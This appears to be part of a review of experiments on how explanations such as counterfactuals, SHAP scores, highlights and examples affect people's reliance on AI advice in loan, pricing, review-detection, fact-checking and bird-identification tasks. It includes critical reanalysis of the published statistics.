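DiCE was designed with loan applicants in mind, but Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, tested whether counterfactuals also help the person who decides on the loan. They concluded that counterfactuals were harder to understand than feature attributions but raised people's overall accuracy, which feature attributions did not. Their detailed results only weakly support the claim about accuracy, but do suggest that any improvement came from people rejecting wrong advice.

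### Four explanation types on the same loans

Cau and Spano recruited 288 people online, who on average had little experience with loan decisions. Each person judged eight practice applications and was told the right answer after each. They then accepted or rejected eight more without feedback and earned a small bonus for every correct decision. Each application listed eleven features, such as income and credit history. People who received advice saw it together with the application, so this was a single-decision design.

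The advice came from a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, in this case 100. It was right on about 83% of test cases, and participants saw this figure. But Cau and Spano chose the applications so that the model was right on only five of the eight, because they wanted to see whether people would rely on it too much. They divided participants about equally among six groups:

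| Group | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The application only |
| Advice only | The model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its test accuracy |
| Nearest neighbours | The advice and the three most similar past applications, with the model's prediction for each |
| Feature attribution | The advice and a bar chart of SHAP scores |
| Rule | The advice and an anchor, with its precision and coverage |
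| Counterfactual | The advice and three altered applications from DiCE |

The model's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100%, was between 9% and 43% for four of the applications and between 68% and 85% for the other four.

Cau and Spano had predicted that feature attributions would produce the highest accuracy. Because they were running several tests, they set a stricter significance threshold than usual (p < 0.01). Neither feature attributions (p = 0.035) nor counterfactuals (p = 0.015) met it. The two estimated effects were also nearly the same size. On a loan that people would otherwise judge correctly half the time, they correspond to about 60% accuracy with counterfactuals and 58% with feature attributions.

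No pair of groups differed significantly either. The experiment therefore doesn't show that counterfactuals made people more accurate than feature attributions or advice without an explanation did.

### Correct and wrong advice on loans

Cau and Spano report how often people followed the advice on each of the eight loans. The table below averages these figures across the five groups that saw advice.

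| | High confidence | Low confidence | All loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 88% (2 loans) | 57% (3 loans) | 69% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 79% (2 loans) | 72% (1 loan) | 77% |

Overall, people accepted wrong advice more often than correct advice, so discrimination was about −7 percentage points. This was partly because people followed high-confidence predictions much more often, and two of the three wrong predictions were high-confidence, compared with only two of the five correct ones. On the high-confidence loans alone, discrimination was about +9 points. With only eight loans, the details of a single application can also make a large difference. Only 44% of people accepted one correct, low-confidence recommendation to reject a loan.

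A follow-up analysis estimated the effect of counterfactuals separately for correct and wrong advice, using log-odds, a common scale for measuring changes in probability. Counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the model was wrong. The estimated effect was 0.84 lower when the model was right, leaving an increase of only 0.03.

These numbers imply that the gain came almost entirely from rejecting more wrong advice. If 20% of people would otherwise reject a wrong recommendation, an increase of 0.87 would raise that to about 37%. Acceptance of wrong advice would fall by about 17 points while acceptance of correct advice stayed about the same, so discrimination would rise by about 17 points.

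Cau and Spano interpret the results differently. They write that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct predictions, but may sometimes confuse people when the AI is already correct. These claims conflict because, on a task with two possible answers, anyone who follows a correct prediction is right. The first claim comes from comparing how counterfactuals affected acceptance of correct and wrong advice. That comparison would give the same result if counterfactuals led people to accept less wrong advice without accepting more correct advice, and this reading fits both sets of numbers.

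Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar in a recidivism experiment, where people who saw diverse counterfactuals did better on the cases the model got wrong but no better overall. This makes the loan result more persuasive, but that result comes from an analysis Cau and Spano had not planned as a main test, and it depends on three wrong recommendations and about 48 people who saw counterfactuals. The p-value for the estimated difference between correct and wrong advice (0.013) is also above their threshold of 0.01.

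Participants rated counterfactuals as significantly harder to understand than feature attributions. But when the model was right, those who saw counterfactuals found the decisions easier by about half a point on a seven-point scale. One participant used the counterfactuals to work out something like feature scores, saying that going through the altered applications helped show "which attributes are more important and influential than others". Ten of the people who were shown feature scores wanted to know why the features had the weights they did.

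Participants shown nearest neighbours and those shown counterfactuals both saw three other applications with the differences highlighted, so the two displays looked almost identical. But the nearest neighbours had no measurable effect. This may be because a counterfactual always shows a case the model would have decided differently, while the closest past applications may all have received the same prediction. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

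Another 2025 experiment, *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, compared counterfactuals with rules and feature importance in predictive process monitoring, which forecasts how a business process will turn out. According to Cau and Spano, it also found that counterfactuals improved performance, although people were less satisfied with them and understood them less well. The improvement could come from accepting more correct advice, rejecting more wrong advice, or both.

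### Confidence had a larger effect than the explanation

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) combined part of the loan data with data from an experiment in which people screened job candidates. They left out the groups that saw counterfactuals and compared feature attributions with what they call model-centric explanations, which were anchor rules for the loans and summaries of the model's general behaviour for the job candidates.

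The main analysis covered 1,066 decisions on which the AI was right. The accuracy figures below follow from the estimates of their statistical model.

| | Low AI confidence | High AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centric explanation | 49% | 73% |
| Feature attribution | 59% | 81% |

High confidence raised accuracy by 22 to 24 points, more than the 8 or 9 points gained by using feature attributions instead of model-centric explanations. But the AI was right in all of these cases, so the table would look the same if high confidence and feature attributions made all advice more persuasive, including wrong advice.

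A second analysis covered only the 133 decisions where the AI's advice was wrong and its confidence was low. In these decisions, feature attributions appeared to reduce overreliance among people low in need for cognition, the personality trait of enjoying effortful thinking, and increase it among people high in that trait (p = 0.041).

The numbers behind this finding are inconsistent. Cau and Spano write that 11% to 28% of people copied the wrong advice, depending on the group, but the estimates in their table imply 62% to 81% for the job candidates. In the original loan experiment, 72% of people accepted the one wrong recommendation that had low confidence, which falls within the higher range. The evidence for a personality effect is therefore weak. Cau and Spano call the analysis confirmatory, but it reuses data from their earlier experiments, so it is not an independent check of the loan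 results.

### Several explanation types together

Like Ibrahim and colleagues, Cau and Spano recommend combining explanation types. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a combination on the same loan dataset and found that it sharply increased overreliance.

Their 306 participants each judged ten loan applications in an initial-then-final design. The AI was right on 70% of them. A control group received the AI's advice without an explanation. The other groups could consult five kinds of explanation:

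- SHAP scores
- a counterfactual with the smallest possible change
- a tool for altering the application and seeing the new prediction
- a chart of how one feature affects predictions in general
- the path through a decision tree that led to the prediction

One group could view these explanations on a dashboard with a tab for each. A second group accessed them through a scripted chat assistant, and a third used a version of that assistant that also asked people to compare the explanations with their own reasons. The fourth group could type any question to an assistant that ran on GPT-4, a large language model.

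The last two columns of the table are calculated from the average accuracy and the average share of final answers that matched the advice. Rounding could shift them by up to about two points.

| Group | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| Scripted chat | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 90% | 87% |
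| Scripted chat about own reasons | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4 chat | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 87% | 93% |

RSR fell significantly in every group with explanations. When the AI contradicted their correct first answers, people without explanations kept more than half of those answers, compared with 29% for people with the dashboard and 11% for people with the GPT-4 assistant. RAIR rose in all four groups, but the increase was significant only with the basic scripted chat.

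Discrimination was about 6 points with advice alone, between 0 and 3 points with the dashboard and the two scripted assistants, and about −6 points with the GPT-4 assistant. He et al. did not test these differences, and some may be due to chance, but there is no sign that access to five explanation types made people better at telling good advice from bad. Accuracy was slightly, though not significantly, higher in all four explanation groups than with advice alone, as one would expect if people simply accepted more advice from an AI that is usually right.

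Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the cause. People with advice alone took 22 minutes on average, while those with the dashboard took 34 and those with the GPT-4 assistant took 62. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning they thought they understood the AI better than they did. In support of this, the GPT-4 group did worst on a test of understanding that compared the features people named as most important with the SHAP ranking. The assistant's fluent answers may have made the advice seem more plausible without making its weaknesses easier to see.

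People could consult any of the five types of explanation, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of counterfactuals or SHAP scores. Unlike in Cau and Spano's experiment, people also gave a first answer and could explore the explanations themselves. Either difference might explain why overreliance rose here, while counterfactuals seemed to reduce it in the earlier experiment.

### Rent recommendations with no right answer

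Two other experiments asked people for prices instead of yes-or-no decisions. In *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023), people imagined subletting six apartments. For each apartment, they named a rent, saw a recommendation from what they believed was an AI, and then named a final rent. A higher rent would bring more profit but make it harder to find a tenant.

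The researchers removed people who failed attention checks or gave extreme answers, which left 380 of the 798 who finished the survey. Of those 380, 130 saw no explanation, 143 saw feature importance and 107 saw counterfactuals. Both types of explanation were short sentences. Feature importance named the features behind the recommendation, while a counterfactual also described how different values would have changed it.

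The experiment measured reliance by weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their first price towards the recommended one:

weight of advice = (final price − first price) ÷ (recommended price − first price)

If someone first asks for $1,000, the AI recommends $830, and they settle on $881, they have moved $119 of the $170 between their first figure and the AI's. The weight of advice is therefore 0.7. It would be 0 if they ignored the recommendation and 1 if they adopted it fully.

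| Average weight of advice | No explanation | Feature importance | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends a higher rent | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| AI recommends a lower rent | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Across all recommendations, neither explanation type significantly affected reliance, and the two types did not differ significantly from each other. People followed advice to lower the rent significantly more closely than advice to raise it. When the researchers analysed the two directions separately, counterfactuals significantly increased reliance on advice to lower the rent, but not on advice to raise it. Feature importance had no significant effect in either direction. Scores on a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups.

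The researchers conclude that the direction of the change mattered more than the explanation. They suggest the reason is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losses more than one values equal gains. A higher rent might leave the apartment empty, and fear of this might outweigh any explanation. But people who saw no explanation followed advice to raise the rent as closely as advice to lower it, which loss aversion alone would not predict. The effect of direction seems to have come from the groups with explanations, perhaps because the explanations for lowering the rent were more convincing than those for raising it.

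This experiment could not test whether people could tell good advice from bad, because there was no true price to make a recommendation right or wrong. The supposed AI was a program that moved each person's first price up or down by a random amount between 10% and 20%. Because the adjustment was random, the explanations could not describe how the program had reached its recommendation. Counterfactuals still made people follow some of these recommendations more closely, so an increase in reliance is not evidence that an explanation has given people useful information about the advice.

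### Single-point and interval counterfactuals for house prices

The house-price experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* used a real model and real errors. According to the methods section, the researchers randomly assigned each of the 236 participants to one of four groups, which received no explanation, SHAP scores, single-point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The comparison of explanation types was therefore between different people, though each person completed all three tasks in sequence. The abstract instead describes a within-subjects design, in which every participant would see every type of explanation.

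The AI, another random forest, predicted Dutch house prices from ten features. A price has no opposite class, so the researchers defined a counterfactual as a set of changes that would lower the predicted price by €50,000. The single-point version gave the closest altered house that met this target. The interval version gave a range for each feature, a tenth as wide as that feature's full range in the data.

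*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to prefer ranges. It argues that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about how a model behaves unless it comes with a region of stability, a range of nearby cases for which the new prediction still holds. Suppose a bank's model would approve an applicant with a monthly income of €3,000 but reject the same applicant at €3,100. The counterfactual "with an income of €3,000, you would have been approved" is true, but an applicant would wrongly conclude from it that earning more can only help. The paper acknowledges that a bank may be unlikely to use such an odd model, but argues that someone reading the explanation can't tell whether the bank is using one.

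In the first task, people estimated the true prices of 20 houses after seeing the AI's price for each, with or without an explanation. Those given interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than those given no explanation. Errors were also smaller with single-point counterfactuals (p = 0.08) and SHAP scores (p = 0.16), but not significantly. The researchers found no significant differences between the three explanation types, although they describe interval counterfactuals as superior.

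They also treat the smaller errors as a sign that people understood the model better. But participants could see the AI's price, and anyone who stays close to a fairly accurate prediction will make smaller errors, whether or not they understand the model. The second task tested understanding more directly by asking people to guess what the AI would predict for another 20 houses, without showing them its price. No explanation type made a significant difference to these guesses.

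In the third task, people decided for each of 30 houses whether to let the AI set the price or set it themselves. They saw neither the AI's prediction nor an explanation while choosing, so any effect came from what they had seen earlier. Interval counterfactuals led people to let the AI decide significantly more often than no explanation did, but only in the half of the trials where all ten features were visible. SHAP scores and single-point counterfactuals had no significant effect.

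In the other half, the researchers hid three features, and people in every group chose the AI more than half the time. Missing information gives people a good reason to doubt their own estimate, and this may have mattered more than anything they learned from the explanations.

Handing over more decisions was probably sensible on average, because people tended to make larger errors when they set the price themselves than when they let the AI do it. But this doesn't show that they chose the right houses to hand over. They chose before seeing a prediction, so they couldn't notice when a particular price looked wrong. The result is therefore closer to a change in how often people accepted the AI's advice than in how well they told good advice from bad.

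The researchers acknowledge that they would have needed to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether the extra trust was warranted. A study could also ask people to estimate the price of every house, including the ones they hand over to the AI. This would show whether they kept the houses they would have priced more accurately than the AI, and whether interval counterfactuals helped them choose better.

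## Text experiments on deceptive reviews and fact-checking

Feature attributions for a text can be shown by highlighting words in it. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) compared such highlights with examples on a task that people find very hard. Participants read reviews of Chicago hotels and judged whether each was genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid crowd workers had made up the deceptive ones. The advice came from a linear support vector machine that used only which words a review contained. It classified 87% of the 320 test reviews correctly.

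### Highlights and examples on hotel reviews

Each group had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews after three practice reviews and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. The study used a single-decision design, with one answer per review. The examples were the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive one from the training data, shown with their true outcomes. The heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights, the heaviest in the darkest blue, but did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive".

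| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and examples | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Lai and Tan also tested the explanations without the predicted label. Highlights gave a slight but significant improvement over no help. Examples gave no significant improvement, although people who saw them spent longer on the task than any other group. The benefit of highlights may have depended on the practice reviews. One participant noticed that a deceptive practice review was full of "my" and "I", and then looked for the same pattern in other reviews.

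When people could see the label, examples raised accuracy by 7.8 points and the heatmap raised it by 10.6. Lai and Tan call the heatmap more effective, but they report no significance test for the 2.8-point difference. All the groups would have done better by accepting every prediction.

The heatmap group followed 78.7% of all predictions. Together with the group's accuracy, this is enough to calculate how often people followed correct predictions (*c*) and wrong ones (*w*):

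acceptance: 0.87*c* + 0.13*w* = 0.787

accuracy: 0.87*c* + 0.13(1 − *w*) = 0.725

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.13(2*w* − 1) = 0.062, so *w* is about 0.74 and *c* about 0.79. People with the heatmap therefore followed about 79% of correct predictions and 74% of wrong ones. Discrimination was about 6 points, or between 4 and 7 given rounding in the published figures. This fits Lai and Tan's own breakdown. Every group that saw labels followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but the difference was not significant in the heatmap group.

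With a classifier this accurate, ten points of discrimination add only 2.3 points of accuracy, as shown earlier. The heatmap group's 6 points of discrimination would therefore explain only 1.3 points of its 10.6-point gain in accuracy, even if people who saw the label alone could not tell correct predictions from wrong ones at all. The other nine or so points came from following a good classifier more often.

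Much the same must be true of examples. If their gain had come only from helping people tell correct predictions from wrong ones, they would have needed to widen the gap between the two by about 34 points. A gap that large would easily have been significant with 80 people judging 20 reviews each, but the gap Lai and Tan found with examples was not.

### Random highlights and stated accuracy

Another group saw the label with a heatmap that shaded random words. They followed 73.4% of the predictions, significantly less than the 78.7% followed by people who saw the real heatmap. People who saw only the label followed at most 66%, a limit inferred from their accuracy and the fact that they followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. Random highlights therefore produced more than half of the real heatmap's effect on acceptance.

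Lai and Tan interpret the remaining difference as evidence that people get useful information from the real highlights, beyond a placebo effect. Greater acceptance alone doesn't establish this, because sensible-looking highlights could also make wrong predictions more convincing. The gap in acceptance between correct and wrong predictions was significant with random highlights (p = 0.015) but not with real ones, though Lai and Tan did not test whether the two gaps differed.

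Telling people the model's accuracy seems to have helped them distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones better than the heatmap did. Lai and Tan describe acceptance in the group told the accuracy as similar to acceptance with the heatmap. If it was also 78.7%, the group's own accuracy implies that people followed about 81% of correct predictions and 66% of wrong ones, a gap of 15 points compared with 6 for the heatmap.

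Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reach the same conclusion with a different method. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows, for each case, how likely the AI and the person are to be right. They then require this decision-maker to accept the AI's answer exactly as often as real participants did, but on the best possible cases. The payoff lost through this restriction is called reliance loss, and it comes from accepting too much or too little advice. Any further payoff that real participants lose is called discrimination loss, and it comes from accepting advice on the wrong cases. The heatmap and the accuracy statement led to similar reliance loss, but the accuracy statement led to less discrimination loss.

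Guo and colleagues suggest that people can learn how the AI's predictions relate to the truth from the statement but not from highlights. However, the statement was the same for every review, so people could not use it to tell which predictions were wrong. Perhaps people without highlights paid more attention to the review itself.

Lai and Tan's further tests suggest that people did not use the stated accuracy very carefully. When the statement falsely put the model's accuracy at 50%, people still followed its predictions more often than with no statement. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" lowered acceptance by about 10% and people's own accuracy by about 7%. The accuracy formula predicts about this large a fall if people simply accept less advice and get no better or worse at spotting errors.

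Guo and colleagues consider the hotel-review experiment poorly suited to studying complementary performance, because the classifier was so much more accurate than people that their judgement could add little. They also reanalysed *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with explanations for the AI's top answer, its top two answers, or neither. Explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, with no significant overall improvement. People accepted somewhat too much advice, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from misjudging which advice to accept, and no type of explanation significantly reduced that loss.

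### Highlights when half the advice is wrong

In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, half of the advice was wrong, so accepting more of it could not by itself raise accuracy. The LIME highlights raised RAIR but did not significantly change RSR. Unlike Lai and Tan's heatmap, the highlights also showed which way each word pushed the prediction.

It is easier to see what this means for discrimination if both ratios are expressed as rates of switching to the AI's answer:

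| | Switched to correct advice | Switched to wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 points |
| Advice and highlights | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 points |

Without highlights, people who disagreed with the AI were almost as likely to switch to its answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Highlights widened the gap between these two rates by about 7 points, a more encouraging result than Lai and Tan's. But each of the four rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so the change in the gap has a standard error of roughly 6. The data are therefore compatible with either a substantial improvement in people's ability to tell good advice from bad or no improvement at all.

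Schemmer and colleagues suggest that people use highlights more to learn about the task than to judge the AI. This could explain why people corrected more of their own mistakes without getting better at rejecting the AI's. The study did not measure learning, but the researchers suggest that later studies test for it by having people judge some reviews alone before and after working with the AI.

Highlights had no effect on how much people said they trusted the AI. People who trusted it more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, as expected if trust makes people accept more advice, both good and bad. Schemmer and colleagues also write that highlights made people more confident in their answers after the advice, and that this partly explains the higher RAIR. But in their table, confidence rose less with highlights (0.06 points on a seven-point scale) than without them (0.19 points).

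*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) tests whether showing people disagreement between explanations can reduce overreliance. It uses the same reviews, partly because the study needed a task in which explanations are easy to understand but don't provide verifiable proof of the right answer. A highlighted word, for example, can hint that a review is fake but can't prove it.

### Explanations and passages in fact-checking

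In fact-checking, by contrast, an explanation can point to evidence that shows whether a claim is true. Language models now write many of these explanations in ordinary sentences, which fit none of the five types compared so far. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations from ChatGPT with passages from Wikipedia. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims. The claims were written by people to be hard to check, and half were true and half false.

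One group saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program. A third saw a short explanation that ChatGPT generated from the same paragraphs, with a verdict on whether the claim was true and the reasons for it. A fourth saw two-sided explanations, with one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the third group's explanation. ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims.

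The last column of the table is calculated from the other two. Someone who is right on 35% of the claims that ChatGPT gets wrong must have agreed with it on the other 65%. For groups that did not see ChatGPT's verdict, the column shows how often their answers happened to match it.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
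| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |

Overall, people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and those with explanations took only one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But people with explanations did better than those with passages when ChatGPT was right and much worse when it was wrong. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, which suggests that errors rarely made them stop and think.

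Since ChatGPT was usually right, following it more often made up for the extra mistakes. If it had been right only half the time, the same rates would give 61% accuracy with explanations and about 67% with passages.

No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the overreliance came from the explanation. People might have followed a bare "true" or "false" just as often. Each group also made only about 70 judgements on claims that ChatGPT got wrong, so chance alone could have produced the 11-point difference in discrimination between passages and explanations.

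When people did catch a wrong explanation, about 41% of the reasons they gave were that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected a claim that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, and then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in the Bronx. A reader can notice this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes, but would need other grounds to doubt a wrong explanation that is consistent.

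Two-sided explanations made people significantly more accurate when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, but significantly less accurate when it was right. Agreement with its verdict fell from 65% to 44% on claims it got wrong, and from 87% to 73% on claims it got right. People may have become slightly better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, but mostly they accepted fewer verdicts. With ChatGPT right on 78% of claims, the net effect is a drop of about six points in overall accuracy. In Lai and Tan's experiment, by contrast, the heatmap raised accuracy a great deal, with little sign that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

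Part of the drop probably came from removing the recommendation, since people who see two opposing arguments have no single verdict to follow. A language model can also produce a convincing argument for a false claim. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins, when he ranked fifth. ChatGPT's supporting argument only repeated the claim and cited Wikipedia as evidence, and this misled some participants.

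Adding passages to the ordinary explanation raised accuracy on wrong verdicts from 35% to 43%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). Si and colleagues write in their introduction that both this combination and two-sided explanations significantly reduced overreliance, but their tests support this only for two-sided explanations. They advise people who want to check a fact to take the extra time to read the passages.

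### Counter-explanations for people who trust the AI too much

If arguments against the AI's answer help when it is wrong and hurt when it is right, it might be better to show them only to people who are likely to accept the AI's answers too often. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with two tasks. University graduates answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. Each person completed 30 cases in an initial-then-final design, learned the right answer after every case, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

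The AI was a simulation that gave a recommendation and a confidence score. In the cases people saw, the version whose confidence matched its accuracy was right 71% of the time, and an overconfident version was right 64% of the time. The large language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations. A supporting explanation gave reasons for the recommended answer. A counter-explanation gave one or two reasons why that answer might be wrong, without rejecting it altogether.

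A first study confirmed that people's trust before a case predicted whether they accepted the AI's advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. They define overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people switched to, and underreliance as the share of correct advice that they rejected. On the science questions, which have only two options, these equal 1 − RSR and 1 − RAIR. The researchers add the two to get "total inappropriate reliance". A fall in this total means that the gap between people's rates of switching to correct advice and to wrong advice has grown, so the total does measure how well people tell good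 advice from bad.

They showed counter-explanations when trust was above 8 and supporting explanations when it was below 5. The table gives the range of changes from the same advice without explanations, across both tasks and both versions of the AI.

| | Counter-explanations at high trust | Supporting explanations at low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error that the explanation targets | Overreliance down 10–23% | Underreliance down 13–31% |
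| Total inappropriate reliance | Down 19–36% | Down 9–38% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Up 8–20% | Up 10–19% |

All the changes with counter-explanations were statistically significant, as were most with supporting explanations. Counter-explanations therefore did more than make people reject good and bad advice alike. Showing counter-explanations on every case brought smaller benefits, and people with high trust who used the overconfident AI did worse than with no explanation. Showing supporting explanations on every case lowered the doctors' accuracy. Using both types in the same session, each at its own level of trust, worked better than using either alone.

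These are some of the best results for discrimination in any of the text experiments, but the groups had only 20 or 30 people. The changes in the table also cover only cases where trust was already high or low, and explanations can themselves change trust. Someone who still reports a trust of 9 after several counter-explanations may differ from someone who reports 9 without having seen any, so comparing only these cases loses some of the protection of random assignment. Across all cases of disagreement, the improvements were smaller but appeared in almost every setting.

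People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer. If counter-explanations came with a similar wait, some of their benefit may have come from the extra time to think. In a separate experiment on the science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason made people with high trust pause for ten seconds without any explanation, and this also reduced overreliance.

The method would also be hard to use at work, because people had to report their trust after each case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from how people had used the system, but their estimates were not accurate enough. People also learned the right answer after every case, which let them adjust their trust to match the AI's performance. A doctor or loan officer may not find out for months, if ever, whether a decision was right.

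### Evidence alongside the explanation

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and wrong answers. People overrelied less when answers came with sources, or when a wrong explanation contained inconsistencies. But people may treat a source as a sign of quality without reading it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in that earlier work clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time.

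Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the advice. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. Each claim came with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open language model, and the model's certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. All participants could open two documents that the model had used. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw no explanation.

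One of the claims was that a windmill could never produce as much energy as it took to build. According to the verdict explanation, this came from a misquotation, and a windmill at a good site could produce that much energy in three years or less. The uncertainty explanation identified phrases in the documents that agreed or conflicted with the claim, and described how each affected the model's certainty.

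For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

| | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Verdict explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

People used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and explanations barely changed this gap. People used both kinds slightly more often with verdict explanations and slightly less often with uncertainty explanations, but neither the overall differences in use nor the differences in how well people told correct verdicts from wrong ones were significant. The model's stated certainty had a clearer effect, with people using 63% of high-certainty verdicts and 47% of low-certainty ones.

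Participants who saw an explanation were less likely to open every document: 55–57% did, compared with 83% of those who saw none. They seem to have used explanations partly as a substitute for reading, but they were not measurably worse at telling good AI advice from bad. Some also checked the explanation against the evidence, and one wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic".

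Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the advice successfully, whatever explanation came with it. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show what people would have done without it. Si and colleagues varied access to passages and found no significant benefit from adding them to an explanation. But they used ten long paragraphs from a search program, whereas Warren and colleagues chose two documents per claim and told people to regard them as reasonably reliable.

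The 37-point gap is also hard to compare with results from other experiments, because choosing to do more research is an easier way to turn down advice than saying it is wrong, and it carries no penalty if the verdict turns out to be right. In trial sessions, Warren and colleagues had asked people to judge whether the claims were true, but people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to direct attention back to its verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) is a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment as a chapter, so it is not a second test of the result.

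Neither fact-checking experiment included examples or feature attributions. Warren and colleagues mention earlier research in which these had little effect on how well people judged claims but could lead them to rely on demonstrably wrong advice.

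## Image experiments comparing examples, prototypes and heatmaps

Casolin and colleagues compared examples with heatmaps directly on bird photographs and found that examples made people accept more correct advice and more wrong advice. Examples could still help people spot wrong advice in photographs, where they can often see for themselves whether a prediction is right. A photograph of a similar bird gives them something to compare with the original, whereas a heatmap only marks parts of the picture they are already looking at. Other experiments suggest that examples work better when the AI's mistakes are visibly different from the truth.

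### Heatmaps and examples for identifying birds

The 274 participants each named the species of 12 birds, using a reference photograph of each species. They answered, saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 images, or 58%. Casolin and colleagues chose this accuracy to match that of people in their pilot studies. Participants knew only that the AI was about as accurate as an average person, and they did not learn their own scores until the end.

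One group saw only the AI's suggestion. Another also saw a SHAP heatmap, which scores pixels instead of features such as age or income. A third saw the two training photographs that the network represented most similarly to the current one, without species labels. The last group saw those two photographs with SHAP highlighting.

The table below gives the average RAIR and RSR for each group. The third column is 100% minus RSR, the share of correct first answers that people abandoned after wrong advice. The gap is RAIR minus this share, so a larger gap means people were better at telling which advice to follow.

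| Explanation | RAIR | RSR | Correct answers lost | Gap | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 11.2% | 29.9 points | 66.9% |
| Heatmap | 33.1% | 83.7% | 16.3% | 16.8 points | 65.5% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 20.7% | 28.3 points | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 27.3% | 23.1 points | 63.4% |

Compared with no explanation, examples raised the share of mistakes that people corrected by about 8 points, but they also raised the share of correct answers that people lost by 9 to 10 points. The gap between the two shares stayed about the same. With heatmaps, people corrected fewer mistakes and lost more correct answers, so the gap shrank by 13 points. Showing both examples and heatmaps had much the same effect as showing examples alone, except that people lost even more correct answers.

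Not all of these differences are reliable. RAIR and RSR both varied significantly across the four groups, but most of the significant follow-up tests pool the two groups that saw examples. Compared with the group without explanations, the pooled groups had a significantly lower RSR but not a significantly higher RAIR. Their RAIR was significantly higher only than the heatmap group's. The evidence that examples led people to abandon correct answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they helped people fix mistakes. Heatmaps did not differ significantly from no explanation on either ratio.

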